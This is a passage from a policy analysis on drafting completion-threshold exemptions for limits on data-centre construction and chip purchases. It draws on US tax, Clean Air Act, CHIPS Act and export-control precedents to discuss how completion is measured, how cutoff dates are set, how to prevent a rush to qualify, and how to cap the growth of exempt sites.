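A drafter also has to say which measure of power capacity counts. A site might have a 200-megawatt substation but cooling for only 50 megawatts of servers. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), deals with a similar problem for small solar farms, whose panels may be able to produce more power than their inverters can convert for the grid. It uses the lower of the two capacities. By the same method, the data centre would have 50 megawatts in service.

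Chips should be measured by computing power rather than by number. If a tenth of a site's planned chips are Nvidia H100s that are already running and the rest will be B200s, the site has less than 5 percent of its planned total processing performance (TPP), because a B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100. Planned TPP is also less certain than a building's planned size, because a developer can switch to a newer chip until late in the project.

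The choice of measure should depend on what the ban restricts. If a government wants to avoid wasting buildings that are costly to abandon, physical work excluding chips is the best of the five measures, although it is only a rough guide to what the developer would lose. If it wants to ban foreign chips without removing them from data halls already in use, it should measure chips installed. Budget spent is the least suitable for either purpose because it combines spending on buildings, which nobody can move, with spending on chips, which the owner can often resell.

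### One project or two phases

Suppose the developer divides the same site into two phases with budgets of $2.0 billion each. If all the work so far belongs to the first phase and the developer declares only that phase, it has spent $1.06 billion of the $2.0 billion budget. The declared phase is therefore 53 percent complete, twice the percentage for the whole site, even though no more work has been done.

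The 53 percent figure is based on assigning the whole shell to the first phase. If both phases will use the shell, a regulator could split its cost equally between them. The first phase would then be 43 percent complete and the second 10 percent. With a 30 percent threshold, the developer could finish the first phase but would have to stop the second. If the regulator treated the site as one project, the developer would have to stop both.

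### Tax law: has construction begun?

Some US laws that have long been subject to these disputes define either the start of a project or its completion, rather than setting a threshold partway through construction. US tax law has used both physical work and spending to define the start.

In July 2025 Congress ended two tax credits for wind and solar facilities that enter service after 2027, unless construction began by 4 July 2026. Before July 2025, developers could show that construction had begun by doing significant physical work or by incurring at least 5 percent of the cost, according to Mondaq's *A Race to Begin*. They also had to keep making progress.

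The 5 percent test was easy to meet. Under a similar test, the developer of the $4.0 billion data centre would qualify after incurring $200 million in costs. It could reach that amount by buying less than 8 percent of its chips, before digging any foundations.

The IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (Notice 2025-42, 2025) removed the 5 percent test for these credits, except for solar facilities of up to 1.5 megawatts. The change applied to facilities where construction had not begun by 2 September 2025. Most developers then had to pass the physical work test, which sets no minimum amount of work or spending. Digging a wind turbine's foundation is enough. Clearing the site, obtaining permits, arranging finance, drilling test holes or removing old foundations is preliminary and does not count.

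Work in a factory can also count if the developer signed a binding contract before that work began. The contract must be enforceable, and any cap on damages must be at least 5 percent of the price. Parts that the manufacturer normally keeps in stock do not count. If a data centre rule used the same approach, a custom-built transformer could qualify, but a standard server from a warehouse could not.

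The notice was a response to an executive order directing the Treasury to restrict broad safe harbours "unless a substantial portion" of a facility had been built. The physical work test does not really achieve this, since a single foundation can satisfy it. The restriction therefore depends largely on the continuous construction requirement, under which a developer must keep doing significant physical work. However, the IRS excuses many delays, including those caused by bad weather, late permits, grid connections, supply shortages and trouble raising money.

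A developer that finishes within four calendar years after the year construction began does not have to prove continuous work. For example, a wind farm begun in August 2025 qualifies automatically if it enters service by the end of 2029. The same deadline would be too lenient for data centres. The sites in Epoch AI's database take no more than 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so a developer could stop work for months and still meet the deadline.

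The notice treats several facilities as one if they operate as a single project. The criteria include a common owner, adjoining land, a shared substation, a shared permit, one main construction contract and one loan. Most data centre campuses would meet several of these. The IRS makes this judgement in the year the last facility enters service, which may be years after the cutoff date. Under a construction ban, developers would need an answer much sooner, because they have to know whether to stop work.

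The same definition of a project can help developers under one test and hurt them under another. If an exemption depends on whether construction has begun, work on one building can protect a whole campus, so developers want officials to count the campus as one project. If it requires a certain percentage of the project to be complete, a developer with one building further along than the rest usually wants officials to count that building separately.

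Tax law also covers equipment that changes hands. In one of the notice's examples, a developer spends $60,000 on parts and sells them to an unrelated company, which uses them in a $1 million facility. The buyer cannot count the seller's earlier work towards its own start date. But a developer that moves its own parts to another site can still count them. A drafter who counts chips as progress needs a similar rule, or the same chips could help several sites qualify in turn.

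When a data centre is built in a converted building, like the commercial site in Gansu, it is unclear whether the existing structure should count towards completion. A rebuilt wind or solar facility can qualify as new if used parts make up no more than 20 percent of its value, and only work on the new parts shows that construction has begun. Under the same approach, a data centre's walls and roof would not count if they predate the project.

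### The Clean Air Act has two definitions of starting

US air-pollution law requires a permit to build a large new source of pollution, which can include a data centre with enough generators or gas turbines. The law uses two terms for the start of construction. "Commence" originally determined which projects were exempt from the permit requirement, while "begin actual construction" determines what work needs a permit first.

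When Congress introduced the requirement in 1977, it exempted projects that had commenced construction by 7 August that year. The owner had to have all the other permits required before construction, and to have either started continuous physical work on the site or signed binding contracts to build the facility within a reasonable time. Contracts counted only if the owner could not cancel or change them without substantial loss.

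This test is a good model for a data centre exemption because it requires both permission and a serious commitment. The example site would pass if it had its permits, and so would an empty field with a permit and a firm construction contract. But "substantial loss" and "reasonable time" are open to dispute. A drafter could replace the first with a minimum cancellation cost, such as 10 percent of the contract price, and the second with a fixed completion date.

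The definition of "begin actual construction" has been much stricter. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let developers clear and level land, order equipment and store it on site before they had a permit, but not install foundations, building supports or underground pipes. A 1986 memo extended the ban to anything needed to accommodate the polluting equipment.

EPA feared that officials would find it hard to refuse a permit once a developer had built half the plant. In 1996 it warned about companies putting "equity in the ground", according to its *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). An exemption for half-built data centres deliberately gives developers the same kind of advantage.

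EPA has since moved away from this approach. In September 2025 it told officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that they could let the chipmaker TSMC build the core and shell of a factory before the company had an air permit. The permission did not cover the polluting equipment or its foundations and pipes, and TSMC bore the risk that the county would later refuse the permit.

In May 2026 EPA proposed a similar rule for the whole country. Developers would need a permit only before the "initiation of physical on-site construction of pollutant-emitting activities" (quoted in Jenner & Block, *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting*, 2026). EPA (2026) named data centres among the projects that would benefit and gave concrete pads, wiring and piping as examples of early work. The proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. Waters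 still treated it as a proposal in mid-September (*EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns*, 2026).

The proposed test depends partly on whether a structure could have another use. A developer could put up a plain building that might become a shop or a factory, but would need a permit before installing parts that could be used only in a source of pollution. A compute buildout limit could likewise count only work specific to a data centre. The example site's shell might then not count towards completion, while its power and cooling would still be half done.

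If the proposal becomes final, developers will be able to complete much more of a data centre before they know whether they can run its generators. The example site could be 57 percent complete, measured by physical work, and still lack an air permit. An exemption based only on physical work would protect the site from a new compute limit, even though the state could refuse the air permit. An exemption that required all existing permits, as the 1977 exemption did, would not cover the site.

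EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act is about whether equipment pollutes and gives the agency no reason to stop owners from making costly investments early. That may be the correct reading of the Act, but a drafter should be careful about copying a definition written for pollution permits into an exemption. An earlier starting point makes a permit requirement stricter, but it makes an exemption more generous because more projects qualify.

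### Existing chip factories under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States. Companies that accept the money agree to limits on expanding chip production in China and certain other countries for ten years. The limits exempt existing factories that make older kinds of chip, so the government had to define when a factory counts as existing.

The draft of *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, required a factory to be "operating at the semiconductor manufacturing capacity level for which it was designed". According to the final rule, companies objected that few factories always operate at that level, because output changes with demand, a new factory takes time to reach full production, and an otherwise finished one may be waiting for a machine. Some wanted the rule to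 use the full planned capacity instead.

Under the final text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a factory normally has to be "built, equipped, and operating" before the company signs its subsidy agreement. The agreement records the factory's capacity, based on the government's assessment of past measurements. For a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, capacity is the number of wafers it starts processing in a year.

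As an exception, the commerce secretary may treat a factory as existing while the company is still equipping, expanding or modernising it, and may record its planned capacity or any appropriate lower figure. This partly satisfies the companies that wanted planned capacity to count, but they have to persuade the secretary.

The example data centre would fail the normal test because it is not operating. Under the exception, an official could record its full planned computing power, only the tenth already delivered, or something in between. Once both sides had signed, they would know exactly what was exempt, which would make later disputes about growth easier to settle. But the rule sets no formula for choosing the number, so the process resembles China's case-by-case review of projects above 30 percent. The process suits a government dealing with a few subsidised companies better than a city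 with hundreds of permit applications.

The rule also needed a correction about three months after publication. It had defined a "material expansion" only as an increase at an existing facility, which, according to the Federal Register notice, wrongly suggested that companies could build entirely new factories. The amended definition expressly includes any new factory. A compute limit that defined growth only as an increase at exempt sites could have the same gap.

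### What a drafter must specify

A completion threshold has five parts that a drafter should define: the unit of the project, the numerator, the denominator, the date and the certifier. A clause for a buildout limit might read as follows:

> A project is exempt if, at the end of 1 March, the cost of work permanently installed was at least 30 percent of the expected cost of all such work. The project consists of the buildings in its approved site plan. Both figures exclude land, computing hardware and the cost of replacing faulty work. The expected cost is the one in the budget that the project's lenders held on 1 January. An engineer appointed by the regulator must certify both figures.

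This clause treats the approved site plan, which already exists and has clear boundaries, as one project. The whole example site would qualify, including its second phase. A government that wanted to stop the second phase could treat each building or separately powered hall as its own project. It would then need a rule for dividing the cost of shared equipment, such as a substation.

The numerator is the cost of work "permanently installed", so deposits, crated chips and equipment still in a factory do not count. The word "permanently" could cause disputes over modular equipment that a crane can remove in a day, so a drafter might add a list of qualifying items. If the exemption were meant to protect working foreign chips from a purchasing ban, the numerator should instead be the TPP of the chips installed and running.

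The denominator must cover the same kinds of cost as the numerator. Here the denominator comes from an earlier budget, so a later fall in prices cannot change the result. A project without lenders would need another document, such as the budget its board approved. The clause should also allow for a genuine change in design, since a developer might have added a building between January and March.

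The date on which completeness is measured needs a time of day and should be the same for every project, unless the drafter has a reason to treat some differently. If the date is 1 March, an inspector who visits in April must still estimate how much was complete on 1 March. The next section discusses whether the date should fall before or after the government announces the ban, since an announcement gives developers a reason to rush construction.

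The certifier should not depend on the developer for its fee or future work. The developer's own engineer knows the site best but has a conflict of interest, and a regulator's engineer may have to rely on the developer's invoices. The clause should therefore give the certifier access to the site, the accounts and the contractors' records, and say who settles the matter if the developer disputes the result.

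## Setting the cutoff date and preventing a rush to qualify

The developer of the $4.0 billion data centre would need to spend only $140 million earlier than planned to reach a 30 percent threshold. It has incurred $1.06 billion, or 26.5 percent of its budget, and 30 percent is $1.2 billion. It could cover the difference with planned purchases, such as 350 AI servers at $400,000 each. If it borrows at 8 percent and takes delivery three months early, the extra interest would be about $2.8 million. By doing so, it could keep the right to install $2.6 billion of chips.

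Almost any developer in this position will hurry if it has the chance. The cutoff date determines how much time it has.

### Four possible cutoff dates

| Cutoff date | Who can still act to qualify | Fairness | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Nobody, unless news of the ban leaked earlier | Harsh on developers who spent money after the date without knowing about the ban | Highest, especially for an agency |
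| On announcement | Only those who heard or guessed in advance | Judges everyone on what they did under the old law, but gives no warning | Moderate |
| On entry into force | Anyone who can act between the announcement and that date | Gives everyone notice, but favours companies with cash | Lower |
| At a later deadline | Almost anyone, including developers who had not started | Generous to builders and costly for the people the ban is meant to protect | Lowest, unless officials change the test before the deadline |

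Suppose a city announces a ban on 1 May with a cutoff date of 1 February. A developer that spent $15 million on foundations in March gets no exemption, even though it had a permit and no warning. York County's early cutoff was less harsh because it was the date of a special council meeting, so developers had some chance of knowing that stricter rules were coming.

US legislatures have more freedom than agencies to apply a law to the past. In United States v. Carlton (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax amendment that reached back about 14 months, even though the taxpayer had made a deal in reliance on the old text. In Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988), it held that an agency needs express permission from Congress to make retroactive rules. An early cutoff date may stop only future work, in which case it is not retroactive. But an early date cannot remove a vested right that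 state law already gives a developer, so a city in Washington State would gain little from setting one.

A cutoff set at the ban's announcement requires a clear definition of the announcement. If a minister mentions the ban in an interview on Monday and the ministry publishes the text on Thursday, developers have three days to take deliveries. The rule should name one document and the time of its publication.

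If the cutoff is the day the rule takes effect, developers can use even a short notice period to qualify. When the IRS removed the 5 percent spending test for most wind and solar projects in August 2025, developers had about two weeks left to use it, according to Mondaq's *IRS issues new begin construction rules for solar and wind projects*. Those who had read the president's executive order of 7 July had eight weeks. Eight weeks is long enough to pay for equipment but often too short to get a permit. Seattle's two exempt projects also entered the permit process shortly before the city's moratorium took effect.

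A later deadline gives developers a reason to start early, and sometimes legislators want them to. Senator Charles Grassley described the year that Congress gave wind and solar developers as a "yearlong transition" for planned projects. Developers who started early because of that deadline were doing what the law allowed and at least one senator intended. A government that wants to limit total computing power has less reason to encourage early starts.

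### Chinese chip and memory orders before US controls

In August 2023, the Chinese technology companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*, which cites the Financial Times, put the orders at $1 billion for about 100,000 A800 chips due that year and $4 billion for chips due in 2024. Nvidia had designed the A800, a slower version of an earlier chip, to comply with US controls, but buyers feared that Washington would soon ban it too.

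Without a comparison with normal orders, nobody can say how much of the $5 billion the companies ordered because of the expected ban. Nvidia pointed out that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead, as Qian (2023) reported in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*.

The United States announced the new controls on 17 October 2023 and planned for them to take effect after 30 days. A week later, Nvidia disclosed that the government had made them effective immediately for its main AI chips, including the A800. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese companies' orders for 2024 were worth more than $5 billion, somewhat above the August figure. Ordering early did not help buyers get chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped. If the rule had exempted signed contracts, they could have received chips worth at least four times what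 they had ordered for 2023.

A larger wave of orders followed in early 2025. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in three months, ahead of a possible US ban on their sale, according to Liu in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. This figure also counts orders, not deliveries, and demand for AI computing was already growing quickly, so the possible ban may not explain all of them.

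Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, had most of a year to prepare for US controls. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024, according to three sources cited in the Taipei Times (2024). The US government was still preparing the HBM restrictions in late November, according to Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024), and announced them in December.

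A source in the Taipei Times report said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. That shows how important Chinese buyers were to Samsung, but it doesn't measure the stockpile, because the report gives no figure for a normal year and some of the memory probably went straight into new chips.

In 2023 and 2024, companies reportedly began stockpiling months before each announcement. A cutoff on the day of the announcement would have come too late to stop them. Such a cutoff works only if the government keeps its plans secret, which is difficult when it has to consult allies and industry.

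### The wind and solar rush before July 2026

The federal tax credits for wind and solar projects are worth at least 30 percent of a project's cost, so developers had a strong reason to begin construction by the 4 July 2026 deadline.

Orders and developers' own accounts are the most direct evidence of a rush. US wind turbine orders between April and June 2026 were the highest in three years, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited in Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026). The Texas developer OCI Energy began construction on six projects in 2025 and nine in the first five months of 2026. Its chief executive told Hering and Errick (2026) that the company had to start "for the sake of the tax credits".

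Estimates for the whole country are less certain. Wood Mackenzie put the solar capacity that had effectively secured credits at more than 200 gigawatts, nearly enough to double the existing US solar fleet. Groom (2026), in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*, called the data preliminary. Wood Mackenzie's figures for wind were 16 gigawatts onshore and 7 offshore. In February, Crux, a marketplace for tax credits, had estimated a total of 170 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive.

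The energy marketplace LevelTen counted only about 33 gigawatts in late 2025, but its figure covered projects due by the end of 2028. Latitude Media's *Most solar and wind projects are safe harbored* reported that 76 percent of those solar projects and 86 percent of the wind projects had secured credits. All three firms sell services to the energy industry, and outsiders cannot easily see some of the steps they count, such as equipment payments.

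The 200 gigawatts also include projects that developers would have started without the deadline, and some that they secured before Congress passed the law. Developers had been securing projects on a large scale since mid-2024, a year earlier, according to Canary Media's *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump's obstacle course for tax credits*. Some large companies had secured 10 to 15 gigawatts each.

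Wood Mackenzie expects developers to install about 40 gigawatts of solar a year until the end of the decade, E&E News reported in *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out*. At that rate, the secured projects would take about five years to build. Groom found that many had no buyers for their power yet, and developers will probably never finish some of them. The rush brought forward the legal start of these projects much more than their completion.

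A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology indicates how much a generous deadline can weaken a policy. It estimated that the United States would still get 74 percent of the new clean power capacity expected under the old law, according to DiGangi (2026) in *IRA clean energy gains mostly on track despite OBBBA, says MIT study*. This modelled figure includes projects that make sense without a credit, so the rush to qualify explains only part of it.

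The deadline also favoured large companies. An analyst told Hering and Errick that serious developers had prepared long in advance, while some small ones were scrambling. S&P Global's *Permitting obstacles impede renewables rush ahead of US tax credit deadlines* (2026) reported in April that permit delays made it harder for others to start in time. A long deadline for a data centre exemption would probably also favour large companies, since a large technology company can order transformers for ten sites before it knows which it will build.

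### A court rejected the stricter test

The IRS removed the 5 percent test in an August 2025 notice that was meant to stop developers from manipulating the deadline. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the notice on 6 June 2026 in *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). The judge found that the IRS had reaffirmed the test repeatedly since 2013, that developers had relied on it, and that the agency had not properly considered this before removing the test.

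The IRS justified the change in a single paragraph of the notice. It said the change would prevent "artificial manipulation", but did not explain how a project that passed the 5 percent test could involve manipulation. Government lawyers later said the problem was equipment stockpiling. The judge was not persuaded that this was the agency's real reason, partly because the IRS had kept the test for other kinds of clean power. The IRS had also not explained why it rejected milder remedies that commenters had suggested, including audits, new reporting duties and a refusal to count equipment from certain foreign suppliers.

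The change of test also raised costs for a small developer. Hopi Utilities Corporation, which belongs to the Hopi Tribe, had spent 5 percent of the expected cost of a solar project by December 2025, which would have been enough under the old test. Because of the notice, it had to pay for faster reviews, lawyers and extra staff to start physical work in time.

The ruling came too late to help many developers. A tax lawyer quoted in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026) expected little change in behaviour with less than four weeks left before the deadline. The judge expected the time for appeals to run past the deadline, so a developer that relied on the restored test in June risked losing its credit if a higher court overturned the ruling.

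Under the decision, a US agency can still tighten an exemption to stop a rush, but it must consider who relied on the old test and explain why a milder remedy would not work. An agency writing the first exemption from a new compute limit would have an easier case, since no developer could have relied on an earlier version.

### Ways to reach the threshold

Prepaying is the simplest way to rush to qualify if an exemption counts spending. Tax law limits when prepayments count. The law firm Akerman explains that a company using accrual accounting generally incurs the cost of goods only when it receives them or takes legal ownership. However, it can count the cost when it pays if it reasonably expects delivery within 105 days of paying. If an exemption used the same rule, the example developer could not count a deposit on chips due next year, but it could count $140 million paid on the last day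 before the cutoff for servers due in three months.

Token site work is much more useful under a rule that requires only that construction has begun than under a 30 percent threshold. Many developers satisfied the tax rules by having a manufacturer start work on a main power transformer, which McGuireWoods' *IRS Notice 2025-42 leaves beginning of construction guidance for wind and solar* calls a popular method. That work is real, but the project site can remain empty for years after it starts.

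A developer can also change the percentage by redrawing the project's boundaries. Splitting off the first phase can take the example site to 53 percent. Merging projects can help too. Suppose a company has a $1.0 billion hall that is 80 percent complete and plans a $1.5 billion hall next door. If officials treat the two as one project, it is 32 percent complete, and the company can build the second hall even if it hadn't started it before the cutoff.

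Shrinking the declared project costs even less than prepaying, because the developer spends nothing extra. The example developer has incurred $1.06 billion, which meets the 30 percent threshold if the declared budget is about $3.53 billion. It can reach that budget by removing $470 million of chips, or 18 percent of the chips it planned, and can ask to add them back later.

A company with two sites could also put the same 350 servers at one site for the first inspection, then drive them to the other before the second inspection. If the company owns the servers and truthfully reports where they were on the cutoff date, only one site can count them. But both sites might qualify, even with truthful reports, if officials let each site choose its own measurement date.

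Backdating, unlike working faster, requires a false record. A supplier might date an invoice 27 February when it delivered the goods on 3 March, or the supplier and the developer might sign a contract after the cutoff and put an earlier date on it. The developer gains the same few percentage points either way, but backdating doesn't move construction forward.

The rule should state which of these methods are lawful. Adding a night shift or paying a supplier for early delivery is ordinary business, even if the only motive is to qualify. Splitting or shrinking a project is harder to classify. The developer is reporting truthfully if it has really dropped part of its plan, but not if it has already promised the missing capacity to a customer. The rule could require the developer to disclose all its plans and contracts for the land, and revoke the exemption if it hides any. A later section covers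 the statistical signs that builders are manipulating their figures.

Private investors may do some of the checking. After the July deadline, investors and buyers of clean power projects began to question whether hurried work qualified, according to Law360's *Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush*. If officials could cancel an exemption based on a false claim, a bank lending to a data centre would have the same reason to check.

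### Dates and measures that are harder to exploit

Only a cutoff date earlier than the ban's announcement prevents developers from rushing real work to qualify, because any work done in response to the announcement comes too late to count. It does not prevent backdating, and makes it more tempting because a false document becomes the only way for later projects to qualify. It also penalises developers who spent money between the cutoff and the announcement without knowing a ban was coming. A hardship exception could protect those who can show a binding commitment and a loss they cannot recover, but officials would have to examine each claim.

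A ban that takes effect immediately leaves no gap between announcement and enforcement. The US government did this in October 2023, which cut short the time Nvidia had to ship chips. But companies then have no time to adjust, and officials have no time to find mistakes. Even the IRS notice, which did not take effect immediately, needed correcting. Within hours, the agency quietly changed an example that had confused the industry, according to McGuireWoods. A government that acts without notice needs a savings clause for goods in transit and a quick way to correct the text.

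Like an early cutoff date, the choice of measure can help limit a rush to qualify. A solar executive told Hering and Errick that planning, permits, grid connections and construction "simply can't be rushed". The example developer can receive $140 million of servers in a few days, but to add $140 million of installed power and cooling, it would have to finish more than a third of what remains, which would probably take months. If a rule counts only installed work, a few weeks' notice gives developers little advantage, so the rule can use a later and fairer cutoff date.

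### Continuous-work and anti-splitting rules

A continuous-work rule stops a developer from securing an exemption by doing a little work and then leaving the site idle. Its strength depends on what counts as work. Mondaq explains that some developers could previously satisfy the tax rules with "continuous efforts" towards completion, while the August 2025 notice required physical construction to continue. Negotiating with customers might meet the first standard but would not meet the second.

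The stricter standard can cause waste, because a developer whose main customer has withdrawn would have to keep building to protect its exemption, even if it made more sense to pause for six months. If the rule excuses such pauses, officials have to decide which reasons are genuine. The stricter standard also does little in the example, because the developer there intends to keep building anyway.

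Anti-splitting rules require officials to count related facilities together. Troutman Pepper Locke's *IRS issues beginning of construction guidance in response to July executive order* explains that the IRS notice kept the 5 percent test for small solar facilities, but with an aggregation rule. Without that rule, a developer could have divided one large solar farm into many small ones to use the test.

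Aggregation can also help a developer that wants to merge projects. To prevent both tricks, a drafter could fix each project's boundaries using a plan filed with officials before the cutoff date, and bar later changes that help the developer qualify. This would sometimes be unfair to developers with an honest reason to revise their plans. It might also treat two separately financed halls as one project, so that slow work on one stops the other.

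Under the tax rules, the buyer of a partly completed project can keep the seller's start date if it buys more than just equipment, according to Moss Adams' *New Treasury guidance on “beginning of construction” rules* (2025). This lets a struggling developer recover some of its money, but a company could also start several projects before the cutoff solely to sell the exempt sites to competitors that missed the deadline.

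### Graduated treatment

A single threshold makes the last percentage point of completion needed to qualify extremely valuable. A graduated rule could instead let each site install a share of its planned chips that rises with its completion. Suppose the share rises steadily from zero at 20 percent complete to 100 percent at 60 percent complete. The example site, at 26.5 percent complete, could install 16 percent of its planned chips, worth about $420 million. If it brought forward $140 million of spending, it could reach 30 percent complete and install a quarter of them, worth $650 million.

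The developer would gain the right to install another $230 million of chips, compared with $2.6 billion under a single threshold. But it would still have a reason to hurry, as would the developers of every other site between 20 and 60 percent. Officials would also need accurate figures for all these sites, because each percentage point would now be worth $65 million of chips on a site of this size.

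The main drawback is that a data centre with only a quarter of its chips may not earn enough to pay for its building. Graduated treatment therefore suits a purchasing ban better than a buildout limit, because under a purchasing ban the developer could fill the other racks with domestic chips. Under a buildout limit, a government could instead charge developers of less complete sites more to continue, though it would still have to estimate the harm.

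### Case-by-case review

Case-by-case review is the hardest remedy to exploit with a simple trick, because an official can disregard 350 servers that a developer bought the day before the cutoff. The official can also consider how much money the developer would lose by stopping, the factor that matters most under Shavell's reasoning.

While officials decide, the example developer pays about $7 million a month in interest, at 8 percent a year, on the $1.06 billion it has already spent. That is more than twice the $2.8 million it would have paid to rush past a fixed threshold. Its lenders may also refuse to release more money until the decision, and its contractors may leave for other work.

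Discretion also invites the lobbying that Kaplow warned about. An official who can grant the right to install $2.6 billion of chips will be lobbied by the developer, its lenders and the mayor who promised the jobs. Large companies can afford this lobbying more easily than small ones. Even if the official is honest, rejected developers may suspect favouritism when a competitor with a similar site gets an exemption.

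Published criteria, a fixed time limit and written reasons for every decision would reduce these problems and let a court compare similar cases. But the more precise the criteria, the easier they are to exploit. A reasonable compromise is to review only sites near the threshold, for example between 25 and 35 percent complete, and decide the rest automatically. The example site would get a review, and its late purchase of servers would no longer guarantee an exemption. The developer of a site at 24 percent would still have a reason to rush, but reaching 25 percent would only secure a review.

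## Limiting how long an exemption lasts and how far a project may grow

The owner of an exempted data centre will eventually want to change it. Chips wear out or become obsolete, customers ask for more capacity, and another company may offer to buy the site. If the exemption sets no limits, a site that was half built on the cutoff date could keep growing for decades while nobody else is allowed to build.

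### Why caps on floor area or chip numbers fail

Suppose a government exempts a site with 10,000 AI chips, each with a TPP of 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H100. Including cooling, each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts. Every few years, a new generation of chips is three times as fast and uses twice as much power, and the owner installs as many as the exemption allows.

| What the exemption caps | Original chips | Next generation | Generation after that |
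|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (10,000) | 160 million TPP | 480 million TPP | 1,440 million TPP |
| Power (14 megawatts) | 160 million TPP | 240 million TPP | 360 million TPP |
| Computing power (160 million TPP) | 160 million TPP | 160 million TPP | 160 million TPP |

Under a cap on the number of chips, the site has nine times its original computing power after two replacements. A cap on floor area gives the same result if the new chips fit in the same space, and allows even more growth if better cooling lets the owner pack them more tightly. A cap on electrical power slows the growth, because the owner can run only 5,000 chips after the first replacement and 2,500 after the second.

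Only the TPP cap keeps a site's computing power from growing. Under that cap, the owner could still replace the original 10,000 chips with 1,111 of the newest ones, which would cut the site's power use from 14 megawatts to about 6. Most of the hall would then be empty, and the owner would probably lobby for permission to fill it.

TPP is a chip's theoretical top speed, so an owner could get more useful work out of the same TPP by choosing chips with faster memory or improving the software. An inspector also has to identify the model of every chip, which takes longer than measuring a building or reading an electricity meter.

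A half-built site may have no chips on the cutoff date, so a cap based on installed TPP would make its exemption worthless. Officials could instead record a planned figure, as the US commerce secretary may do for unfinished factories under the CHIPS Act. They should base it on chips the developer had already ordered, because a developer who could name any future chip could justify almost any figure.

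### Samsung and SK Hynix: a permission with no end date

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China using American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of such equipment in October 2022, BIS gave both companies a waiver for their existing Chinese factories. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), BIS extended the arrangement a year later by updating the companies' entries on its list of validated end-users. Suppliers can ship to a company on that list without applying for a licence each time.

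The new entries, published in the Federal Register (2023), each named a single factory. Samsung's factory in Xi'an makes NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. The permission covered everything under US export control except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which chipmakers use for their most advanced chips. The companies could use the goods only for civilian purposes, but the entries set no limit on quantity and no end date.

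The permission lasted a little over two years. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would remove both factories from the list, along with a third in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and complained that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The companies had 120 days to obtain licences. BIS said it would grant licences to keep existing factories running, but did not intend to do so "to expand capacity or upgrade technology".

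US export law let BIS make the change without consulting the public first. A company that had bought machines expecting the permission to last had little protection, so a ten-year permission with a strict cap might have been worth more to it than an unlimited one that officials could withdraw at any time.

The difference between running a factory and upgrading it is also less clear than the press release suggests. Replacing a broken pump is upkeep and adding a production line is expansion, but if the maker of a worn-out machine sells only a faster model, replacing the machine both repairs and upgrades the factory. Memory makers have to keep improving their products to stay competitive, so a factory that can never upgrade will eventually close.

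### Annual approvals and an unfilled room in Dalian

The old permission ended on 31 December 2025. Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported the day before that both companies had received licences for 2026. The new licences limit how much equipment suppliers may ship, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

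In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour. The real number may be much lower if the annual licences cover whole factories. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC received an annual licence for its Nanjing factory and said its suppliers would not need individual licences (Cao, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, 2025).

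A disputed application can also take far more than half an hour of work. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, wanted to equip empty cleanroom space at the Dalian factory. Between late August and early November 2026, its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times and drafted several versions of the applications. They argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for two factories in New York costing about $45 billion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade Chinese factories, though the department did not formally refuse.

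The licences had still not been issued by 4 December, when Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. One source said a weaker NAND market also contributed, so the licensing dispute may not have been decisive.

An exempt data centre with an empty hall would raise the same question as the clean space in Dalian. The owner has already paid for the hall and would lose money by leaving it empty, but filling it would increase the capacity that the government is trying to limit. BIS appears to treat equipped production as existing and an empty room as future expansion. A drafter who wants to avoid wasting buildings should record an empty hall's planned capacity in the exemption, while one who wants to freeze computing power should record only what is running.

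Annual renewal gives a government more control than a standing permission, but it turns each renewal into a negotiation. SK Hynix was offering an American factory, which is unrelated to whether it had obeyed the conditions in China. The company was also negotiating a separate licence for 2027 just to maintain the equipment already in Dalian. The 2027 approvals had not been issued by 9 December, according to the Korean news report *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026).

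The same report describes a US defence bill, published the day before, that would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment for China. The bill would exempt existing factories whose owners are headquartered outside China and other countries of concern. Samsung and SK Hynix would qualify but would still need their annual American licences.

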